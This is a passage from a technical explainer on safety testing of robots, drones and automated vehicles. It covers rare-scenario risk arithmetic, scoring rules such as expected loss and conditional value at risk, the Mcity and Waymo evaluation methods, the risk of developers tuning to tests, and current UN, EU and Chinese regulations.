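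The chance of harm per task is

$$P_{\text{harm}} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{done})\,P(\text{done}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{failed})\,P(\text{failed}) .$$

Suppose a robot arm hurts someone in one of every million tasks it completes and one of every 100,000 it fails. If an update cuts its failure rate from 10 to 2 percent, the chance of harm per task falls from 1.9 to 1.18 in a million. An 80 percent drop in failures therefore reduces harm by only 38 percent. If the update also makes the arm faster, harm could rise.

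A video can show that a robot arm touches a person's hand, but not how hard. To measure the force, testers need the physical arm or a physics-based simulator that they have checked against it. According to a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, now divides robots into two classes and specifies a test method for the maximum force of Class I robots. The new edition also adds requirements for cybersecurity and for robots that share a workspace with people.

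The United States has adopted both parts of ISO 10218 in full as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which ANSI describes as covering the manufacture, integration, installation and safeguarding of industrial robots. A force limit protects people regardless of the software's output, which is useful when nobody can list every mistake the software might make, but it does little if the arm is holding a knife. The standard applies only to industrial robots, so it does not cover household robots.

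### People and falling loads in warehouses

Because one company controls the whole warehouse, it can mount cameras over every crossing and count how often people step into a robot's path, which no carmaker can do for a city. Those counts might be quite wrong for another warehouse with narrower aisles or more temporary staff.

Stopping for a person can itself be dangerous if the robot carries a load. Take a robot that moves at 2 metres per second with loose boxes on top. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it stops in half a metre. The boxes slow down only as fast as friction allows, so they slide forward by

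$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g} - \frac{v^2}{2a} ,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the braking, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 they slide 18 centimetres, and with 0.2 they slide 52, perhaps onto the person for whom the robot stopped. Gentler braking would keep the boxes in place with a coefficient of 0.3, but the robot would need 68 centimetres to stop. (The robot is invented and the figures are plain arithmetic.) A simulator that treats the load as part of the robot would recommend hard braking every time.

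There is little published evidence from real warehouses. *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse* (2026) describes a 45-minute test in which four robots steered by cameras on the building completed 76 trips. People had to intervene four times, twice after collisions. Both collisions happened when a robot failed to follow a tight curve, and the researchers adjusted its controller after 17 minutes. There were no collisions in the remaining 28 minutes, but by the rule of three, that is compatible with a rate of about one every nine minutes. The test demonstrated a prototype and can't be used to estimate an injury rate.

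### How one fault can stop a whole fleet

On July 16, 2021, three robots collided and started a fire on the storage grid of a warehouse in Erith, London, owned by the online supermarket Ocado. *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (Bateman, 2021) reports that 15 fire engines and about 100 firefighters responded. The fire damaged less than 1 percent of the grid, according to ITPro's *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire*. But around 800 people had to leave the building, and The Grocer reports that Ocado cancelled thousands of orders or diverted them to other sites.

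Testing one robot at a time can't reveal collisions between robots. A hundred robots form 4,950 pairs, and the robots in any pair can block each other.

Warehouse robots can also fail together without colliding, because they share a map, a network and a central program that assigns their routes. If the map shows a closed aisle as open, every robot may pass its own test and still join the same traffic jam at the aisle's barrier.

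Suppose each robot in a fleet of 100 stops unexpectedly once every 1,000 hours. If the stops are independent, the chance that all 100 stop in the same hour is one in $10^{300}$. But if 1 percent of each robot's stops come from a server they all use, the whole fleet stops once every 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years of continuous operation. If the share is 10 percent, the whole fleet stops almost every year. Reliability engineers call this share the *beta factor*. It can't be measured by testing one robot on a track, because a single robot stops once every 1,000 hours in all three cases.

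Shared systems are a plausible source of trouble. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 faults on 22 robots during one data-collection run with 96 real robots. Computing or network problems caused 19 of the faults, and hardware problems caused nine. The computing and network faults affected 18 robots and lasted a median of 15 minutes. These faults did not stop the whole fleet, but they suggest that testers who concentrate on motors and batteries would miss most faults.

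Some simulators now represent the whole fleet. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2026) presents WareRover, which can make a vehicle break down in the middle of a simulated warehouse and clear a safety corridor around it. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) simulates teams of 20 to 100 robots that lose some of their messages. To estimate risk from these tests, an operator would need to know how often its own servers, networks and vehicles fail, both separately and together, and the best place to find this is its maintenance logs.

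### Drones and crewed aircraft

Drone testers have better exposure data for collisions than other robot testers, because aviation researchers have used recorded traffic to build statistical models of how aircraft fly. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how testers combine these models with importance sampling to estimate the risk of near mid-air collisions. Researchers tested the collision avoidance system ACAS X in simulations of this kind.

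Small drones have much less time to react. A delivery drone that relies on cameras may not detect a helicopter until it is less than a kilometre away, and the drone has to stay within a few tens of metres of its route to avoid buildings and other drones. Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, simulated 10,000 encounters between an Amazon delivery drone and crewed aircraft, using a model of the drone's real flight controller and realistic detector errors.

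They compared two ways of choosing an escape direction. One is to steer away from the point where the drone expects the aircraft to pass. The other is to steer straight out of the plane that contains both flight paths. The second method allows for the fact that cameras measure direction well but distance badly, so the aircraft may pass at quite different points, most of them close to that plane.

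| Aircraft | Encounters | Collisions with no manoeuvre | Steering away from the point | Steering out of the plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloons | 1,339 | 566 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed-wing | 2,679 | 118 | 22 | 12 |
| Helicopters | 4,585 | 234 | 38 | 16 |
| Ultralights | 1,397 | 62 | 20 | 5 |
| All | 10,000 | 980 | 81 | 34 |

When the drone steered out of the plane, 3.5 percent of the collisions remained, compared with 8.3 percent when it steered away from the point. Because both methods were tested on the same encounters, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Steering away from the point also caused 48 collisions that would not have happened if the drone had flown straight on, while steering out of the plane caused nine.

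The 3.5 percent depends heavily on balloons. They account for 13 percent of the encounters but 58 percent of the collisions without a manoeuvre, and both methods avoided nearly all of them. Without balloons, the better method leaves 8 percent of the collisions and the obvious one 19 percent. Callari and colleagues did not weight the aircraft types by how often drones meet them, and they recommend using the separate figures for each type. An operator can apply its own mix with

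$$R = \frac{\sum_t w_t\, c_t}{\sum_t w_t\, c_t^{0}} ,$$

where $w_t$ is the share of real encounters that involve aircraft type $t$, and $c_t$ and $c_t^0$ are the shares of those encounters that end in a collision with and without the manoeuvre.

Even with the right mix, $R$ is only the share of the risk that remains. The researchers moved the aircraft's paths close to the drone, so 980 collisions in 10,000 encounters is not a natural rate. To get collisions per flight hour, an operator also has to know how often such encounters happen. The ranking of the methods can also change. When the researchers halved the vertical room for the manoeuvre, steering away from the point became the better method, leaving 8.8 percent of the collisions compared with 12.7 percent for the other method.

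### Obstacles, wind and lost links

Search methods can also find a drone's weaknesses around obstacles. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a small neural network to predict how close a simulated drone would come to two box-shaped obstacles. They used its predictions to choose which layouts to run in a slower, more detailed simulator. The drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 42 percent of the chosen tests, compared with about 10 percent of randomly generated ones.

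Training the network took 2,716 simulations. Counting those, random testing takes fewer simulations unless the tester needs more than about 360 dangerous layouts on new routes. The network also transferred poorly to some routes where the drone flew differently. The 42 percent includes near misses, defined as passes within 1.5 metres, so it is not a crash rate. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) notes that a drone, like a car on a test track, can pass a test once and fail it the next time.

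Training drones in more realistic simulated wind doesn't always help. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained simulated drones in five kinds of wind, from still air to detailed simulations of the atmosphere, and tested each in all the others at wind speeds of up to 12 metres per second. Training with simple random gusts gave the best results in every kind of wind. The drones were limited by how much force their rotors could apply. The main experiment used a powerful racing drone that hovered in place, so it is weak evidence about a loaded delivery drone that descends between buildings. Huang recommends more realistic wind for drones that are more sensitive to wind.

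*A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) strengthens simulated gusts until the controller fails. Weather records can then show how often real gusts exceed that limit. If they exceed it in one flying hour in 500, and the operator flies anyway, wind alone will cause a failure about once every 500 flying hours. However, a weather station in an open field may understate the gusts around a tower block. The harm from a crash also depends on where the drone comes down, so *PRREACH* (2025) calculates separate probabilities of hitting a person and hitting a building after a rotor fault, a sensor error or a gust.

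None of these drone experiments cuts the radio link to the operator. An autonomous drone can keep flying without a link, but nobody can send it a warning if its landing site fills with people. Testers can easily simulate the loss, but estimating what else goes wrong at the same time is harder. A storm that knocks out a mobile network also brings strong gusts, and it disconnects every drone in the area at once. As with flooded lanes and poor visibility, multiplying the separate frequencies of link loss and strong gusts would underestimate how often they occur together.

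## How should rare cases count in the score and in the decision to deploy?

Once testers know how often a system fails in ordinary and rare scenarios, someone still has to decide whether it is safe enough to deploy. That decision usually depends on a score, and different scores can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### Two systems and six scores

Suppose system A passes 99.9 percent of ordinary tests and 60 percent of rare ones, while system B passes 99.5 percent and 95 percent. As in the earlier example, one scenario in 10,000 is rare, an ordinary failure causes one unit of loss, and a rare failure causes 1,000.

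| Score | What it measures | A | B | How a developer can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pass rate | Share of tests passed | 99.9% | 99.5% | Add easy tests |
| Exposure-weighted failure rate | How often the system would fail in real operation | 0.10% | 0.50% | Improve only the common cases |
| Severity-weighted loss | Average harm per scenario | 0.041 | 0.010 | Assume that rare scenarios are rarer or milder than they are |
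| Average of the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes | Harm in the worst cases | 401 | 51 | Choose a convenient cut-off, or cap the severity scale |
| Worst case | Greatest harm in any test | 1,000 | 1,000 | Stop searching early |
| Mandatory passes | Whether the system handles everything on a list | Fails | Fails | Tune the system to the list |

(The plain pass rates assume that tests occur in natural proportions. The mandatory list is assumed to include the rare tests.)

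A has the higher pass rate and fails about a fifth as often as B, but its expected loss is four times as high:

$$R_A = 0.9999 \times 0.001 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times 0.4 \times 1{,}000 \approx 0.041$$

$$R_B = 0.9999 \times 0.005 \times 1 + 0.0001 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000 \approx 0.010$$

The plain pass rate is the weakest of these scores because it depends on the mix of tests. If more than 1.1 percent of the tests are rare, B has the higher pass rate, even though neither system has changed. A developer whose system passes 80 of 100 tests can raise the score to 98 percent by adding 900 tests that the system is sure to pass.

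Weighting each scenario by its exposure, meaning how often it occurs in real use, removes the effect of the test set's mix of scenarios. The resulting score is useful to an operator who wants to know how often staff will have to rescue a stopped vehicle. It is a poor measure of safety because it counts a scraped bumper as much as a death.

The worst-case score can't distinguish A from B, since both sometimes fail in rare scenarios. It also penalises thorough testers, because a longer search can worsen the score but never improve it. A developer can improve the score by removing a scenario from the operational design domain, but this is legitimate only if the vehicle avoids such situations, as Waymo's flood restrictions were meant to ensure.

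With these severities, a developer scored on expected loss could offset one grave failure by preventing a thousand scraped bumpers. Many people would reject that trade if the grave failure were a known fault that engineers could repair. Mandatory passes prevent it, so they are a sensible minimum for hazards that have already hurt someone, such as a pedestrian under the car after a collision. They don't measure the risk from hazards missing from the list of required tests.

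### Averaging the worst outcomes

*Conditional value at risk* is the average loss in the worst cases. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev published a convenient formula for it in 2000. If $L$ is the loss in a scenario and $1-\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that count as the worst,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-t,\,0)\big]}{1-\alpha} \right\}.$$

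The value of $t$ that gives the minimum is the *value at risk*, the loss at the edge of the worst group. For the worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes, it is one unit for both A and B, so it shows no difference between them. Conditional value at risk adds the average amount by which losses exceed that edge. A has a loss of 1,000 in 0.00004 of scenarios, which gives

$$1 + \frac{0.00004 \times 999}{0.0001} = 400.6 .$$

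A tester can calculate this average from importance sampling results by sorting them from worst to best and adding up their weights. Suppose A completes 10,000 runs, half of them rare. It fails about 2,000 rare runs, each with a weight of 0.0002, so together they count as 0.4 of a run. The worst 1 in 10,000 outcomes have a total weight of one run. Of that run, 0.4 has a loss of 1,000 and the remaining 0.6 has a loss of 1, so the average is again 400.6.

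The result depends heavily on how many outcomes count as the worst.

| Outcomes included | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All (the expected loss) | 0.041 | 0.010 |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 6 |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 401 | 51 |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | About 500 |
| Worst 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Depending on the share, B appears to be anywhere from eight times safer than A to no safer, so the tester should choose the share before seeing the results. The severity scale also needs to go high enough to distinguish the worst crashes. If it ends at 1,000, a crash that kills one person may count the same as one that kills everyone on a bus.

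Conditional value at risk also ignores much of the ordinary harm. If B failed ten times as many ordinary tests, its average loss for the worst 1 in 10,000 would still be 51, but its expected loss would rise from 0.010 to 0.055 and exceed A's. A company that fears a single disaster might still prefer the tail average. For people on the road, expected loss is the better basis for choosing between systems. Reporting the tail average beside it would show how much of the harm comes from catastrophes.

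### Why the assumed frequency must be reported

B's advantage depends on how often rare scenarios occur. Let $\Delta_o$ be the extra share of ordinary tests that B fails, 0.004, and $\Delta_r$ the extra share of rare tests that A fails, 0.35. With severities $s_o$ and $s_r$, the two systems have the same expected loss when the rare exposure is

$$w^* = \frac{\Delta_o s_o}{\Delta_o s_o + \Delta_r s_r} = \frac{0.004}{0.004 + 350} \approx 0.000011 .$$

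| Rare exposure | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0014 | 0.0051 | A |
| 0.000011 | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | Almost equal |
| 0.0001 | 0.041 | 0.010 | B |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.055 | B |

If fewer than about one in 87,500 scenarios are rare ones, A is the safer system. Readers therefore can't check the ranking if the published score omits the assumed frequency of rare scenarios.

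The break-even frequency also shows how precise the frequency estimate must be. The assumed exposure of 0.0001 is almost nine times the break-even value. If that estimate comes from four sightings, the lower end of its 95 percent interval is 0.000027, and B is still ahead there. With only one sighting, the true exposure could be 40 times lower than assumed, which would put A ahead. The ranking depends just as much on severity. If a rare failure counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 1,000, A is slightly better at the original exposure, with an expected loss of 0.0050 compared with 0.0055.

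The safer system still has to be safe enough to deploy. Suppose the maximum acceptable expected loss is 0.02, and B's 95 percent pass rate comes from only 20 rare tests, one of which it failed. B's estimated loss of 0.010 is well below the maximum. But one failure in 20 is compatible with a failure probability of up to 25 percent, which would make the expected loss 0.030. If B instead failed 100 of 2,000 rare tests, the highest expected loss compatible with the results would fall to 0.011, and the tester could justify deploying B, provided the simulator and the assumed frequency of rare cases are accurate.

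### How the Driver Licensing Test turns 723 cases into one result

Mcity's Driver Licensing Test relies on mandatory passes. Each of its 14 scenarios has between 33 and 84 cases, which differ in starting distance and speed and come from the middle three of the five risk levels described earlier. For a cut-in, the levels are:

| Risk level | Braking needed | Included in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Less than about 80% of human drivers use | No |
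| Low | Within the normal human range | Yes |
| Mid | As hard as the hardest 10% to 1% | Yes |
| High | As hard as the hardest 1% | Yes |
| Infeasible | Harder than any recorded driver | No |

The vehicle attempts every case three times and fails the case if any attempt ends in a collision. One failed case fails its scenario, and one failed scenario fails the whole test.

The paper's abstract and introduction conflict, but its results table shows that Autoware.Universe passed six scenarios and failed eight, so the introduction's figure is apparently the number of failures.

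| Scenario | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 of 40 |
| Turning left across traffic | 53 of 53 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist at a crosswalk | 50 of 50 |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 of 40 |
| Vehicle stopped partly in the lane | 84 of 84 |
| Traffic light | 40 of 40 |
| Car drifting over from a lane in the same direction | 39 of 46 |
| Turning right as another car goes straight | 26 of 37 |
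| Cut-in | 32 of 46 |
| Going straight as another car turns left | 36 of 57 |
| Going straight as another car turns right | 33 of 72 |
| Another car merging into the roundabout | 19 of 74 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist away from a crosswalk | 7 of 33 |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 0 of 51 |

Autoware passed 499 of the 723 cases, or 69 percent. It passed 43 percent of the scenarios and failed the test. The breakdown is more useful than these totals. Autoware passed every case with someone at a crosswalk but only one in five of those where the person crossed elsewhere. In one low-risk case, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but Autoware braked only when it was very close, at no more than 2.5 metres per second squared, and hit the pedestrian.

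The score doesn't weight the cases by exposure, so the 69 percent is not a crash rate. The separate Driving Intelligence Test accounts for exposure.

Counting only collisions also hides slow reactions. Liu and colleagues found that Autoware passed a scenario even though it took an average of 1.31 seconds to react to people at crosswalks, longer than 75 percent of human drivers. A vehicle that brakes hard for every shadow could also score well, although it would be a nuisance and might cause rear-end crashes. The researchers left effects on traffic flow for a separate evaluation.

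Requiring a vehicle to pass every run is strict if it gets only one attempt. A vehicle with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision in each of the 2,169 runs would pass the test only 11 percent of the time. But a developer who could take the test ten times would have a 70 percent chance of passing at least once. An authority that uses such a test should therefore limit the number of attempts or publish the results of all of them.

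The track demonstration used a short version of the test, which proves much less. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each of two scenarios, but ten passes are compatible with a failure probability of up to 26 percent.

### Comparing the system with a careful human

The Driver Licensing Test uses human driving to decide which cases are fair, and Waymo also uses human driving to judge the results. *Collision Avoidance Testing*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes a method for simulating conflicts that other road users start and that need an urgent evasive manoeuvre. The scores cover collisions and serious injuries, and Waymo compares its software with a model of human behaviour in the same conflicts.

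Comparing the vehicle with a human driver makes an absolute limit less important. Some conflicts are so sudden that no driver could avoid a crash, and a fixed pass rate would penalise the vehicle for them. If rare scenarios are twice as common as the tester thought, the expected loss rises for both the human driver and the vehicle.

If one driver does better in every scenario, the comparison doesn't depend on how often each scenario occurs. In the 16 conflicts from fatal crashes described earlier, Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's software did better than NIEON, the model of an attentive human, in every event. Its lead within that set would hold whatever weights the events received. The ranking of A and B does depend on the weights, because each does better in one group.

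The result depends strongly on how fast the modelled human responds. The 8-metre cut-in doesn't count against the tested vehicle if the reference driver has the same half-second delay. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the reference driver would need only 7.7 metres and would avoid the collision, making the same crash a failure of the vehicle. (The figures are plain arithmetic.)

NIEON's response time varies and is measured from when events begin to contradict what the driver expected. Waymo (2022) explains that the response is quick when a car ahead suddenly brakes hard and slower when a conflict develops gradually. The model sets a higher standard than an average driver would. Scanlon and colleagues' *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness* describes it as an always-attentive driver that doesn't exist in the human population.

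NIEON measures only how well the vehicle escapes from a conflict. The modelled human takes over at the vehicle's speed and position, so if the vehicle has been following too closely, the human has the same short gap and may crash too. The comparison therefore doesn't detect the tailgating. It also leaves out conflicts that the vehicle itself starts, such as by driving into a closed lane.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver, based on research with the Delft University of Technology. The research paper, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, appeared in *Nature Communications*. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep events close to what they expect. ReD repeats the following steps as a conflict develops:

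1. It updates its estimate of what the other road users are doing and intend to do.
2. It measures how far events have departed from its expectations.
3. It chooses the response that it predicts will work best, which can be braking, swerving or both.

ReD can also represent a driver who notices a risk early and avoids the conflict altogether. In principle, this could expose the tailgating that NIEON misses. Waymo says ReD needs no human annotation, so testers could apply it to thousands of scenarios. That would matter for rare cases, because 16 conflicts are far too few to cover the possible failure modes.

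Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how closely ReD matches real drivers or how Waymo's own software compares with it. A company also has a conflict of interest when it helps to define the standard by which it judges its own product. Waymo has partly addressed this by releasing the research code, under a licence that allows academic benchmarking but not commercial use. It is also working with regulators and the standards body SAE to agree on how to use such models.

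*Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects that the careful and competent driver model used in regulation follows fixed rules and handles interactions among only one to three road users. It proposes using a model learned from large amounts of human driving instead. That could help in dense traffic, but ordinary driving contains few emergencies to learn from. The model may also copy typical drivers' bad habits, which would make it a lower standard than a careful driver.

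### When developers tune to the test

Developers will work on whatever determines their score. This is good if the vehicle learns to handle cut-ins in general. But if engineers know that the test uses cut-ins at gaps of 8, 12 and 16 metres, they may adjust the software until it passes those three and never discover that it fails at 10.

The Driver Licensing Test has this weakness if a developer can see the cases. The researchers divided the possible distances and speeds into cells and put one case at the centre of each cell. A tester could publish the cells but draw a new random point in each cell for every test. The Driving Intelligence Test already randomises the other drivers on each lap, which Liu and colleagues say reduces the risk of gaming.

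Another reply is to keep some scenarios hidden. Suppose a system passes 995 of 1,000 published tests but only 190 of 200 hidden ones drawn in the same way. The hidden pass rate of 95 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, and the hidden result is the better estimate.

Hidden scenarios become less useful each time a developer learns a score. If a company submits twenty equally good versions, each with a true pass rate of 95 percent, the best will score about 98 percent on 200 tests by luck. By choosing that version, the company selects for the hidden set without seeing any of its scenarios. Testers can prevent this by limiting submissions and replacing the scenarios regularly, and they can release the old ones so that engineers can repair the faults they reveal.

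Keeping tests secret or varying them randomly doesn't help if the software is tuned to the simulator. If simulated pedestrians always stop when a car approaches, a vehicle that never yields may pass every published and hidden test. Testers need to repeat some scenarios on a track or in a different simulator to catch this. Hidden tests also can't cover a hazard that neither the tester nor the developer has thought of.

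### What standards and regulations require

Standards and regulations generally leave the choice of scoring rule to the manufacturer. ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which deals with dangers that arise even though nothing is broken, such as software that doesn't recognise a person in yellow clothing. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers are supposed to reduce the risk from hazardous ones, known or unknown. ISO 34502 provides a framework for testing this kind of safety with scenarios. UL 4600 gives methods for assessing the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough.

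Liu and colleagues argue that these standards focus on the vehicle's own functions and cover too little of how it interacts with traffic. They also want an estimate of the overall crash rate. That is reasonable, though they developed a test that supplies one, and a safety case can already include such an estimate.

The rules with legal force differ in how specific they are:

| Rules | Scenarios and simulation | Status in October 2026 |
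|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | No collision in cut-ins within stated limits; comparison with a competent, careful driver in unspecified situations | In force, with amendments put before the UN forum in June 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, automated driving systems | No unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios; criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains | In force since 2022 |
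| UN Global Technical Regulation 26, automated driving systems | Safety case; virtual, track and real-world tests; monitoring after deployment | Adopted in June 2026; countries decide whether to put it into national law |
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving systems | The same requirements as Regulation 26 | Not yet in force |

Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring a pass on a named scenario, because its cut-in rule contains numbers that a tester can check. The Council of the EU listed it among the regulations that the UN forum might amend in June.

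According to the European Commission, performance requirements and tests are not enough for systems as complex as fully automated vehicles, so the EU regulation for these vehicles also requires manufacturers to document that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios. The regulation sets parameters for those scenarios and criteria for judging simulation results. Technical guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, includes an appendix on assessing the credibility of a virtual testing toolchain.

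The new UN rules rely even less on fixed tests. In session notes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a leader of the drafting group explains that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the manufacturer must show that the system "poses no unreasonable risk" and that its tests meet credibility criteria.

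Countries adopted the rules in June 2026 under two international agreements. Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those members on July 30 that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It would then enter into force immediately, at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but doesn't provide for mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must give reasons if it decides it can't.

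China has published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for vehicles that drive themselves under some conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 1, 2027, and to all types from July 1, 2028.

The UN rules also allow *confirmatory testing*, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's claims by testing the system in scenarios the manufacturer hasn't chosen. According to a European Commission proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may select these scenarios after studying the system's description and safety case. Some of the tests may take place in simulation if the toolchain can represent the scenarios. If the assessor doesn't reveal the scenarios beforehand, they work like a held-out set.

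A safety case suits systems that differ too much for one list of tests, and it is harder to tune software to it. But it relies more on judgement. A manufacturer could base its argument on an exposure-weighted failure rate, which would favour system A, and an assessor who doesn't ask about severity might accept it. Under the 1958 agreement, other members would then have to accept the approval, so a lenient assessor can affect road users in many countries.

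Detailed guidance could reduce that risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes a draft meant to clarify what evidence manufacturers should provide and help authorities apply the rules consistently. The drafters expected to restructure and refine it for a UN meeting in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, with final drafts due by January 2029. Either the guidance or the amended rules could include a requirement to state the assumed exposure and severity of each group of rare scenarios, and the frequency at which the conclusion would change. An assessor could then see at once whether a system is more like A or B.
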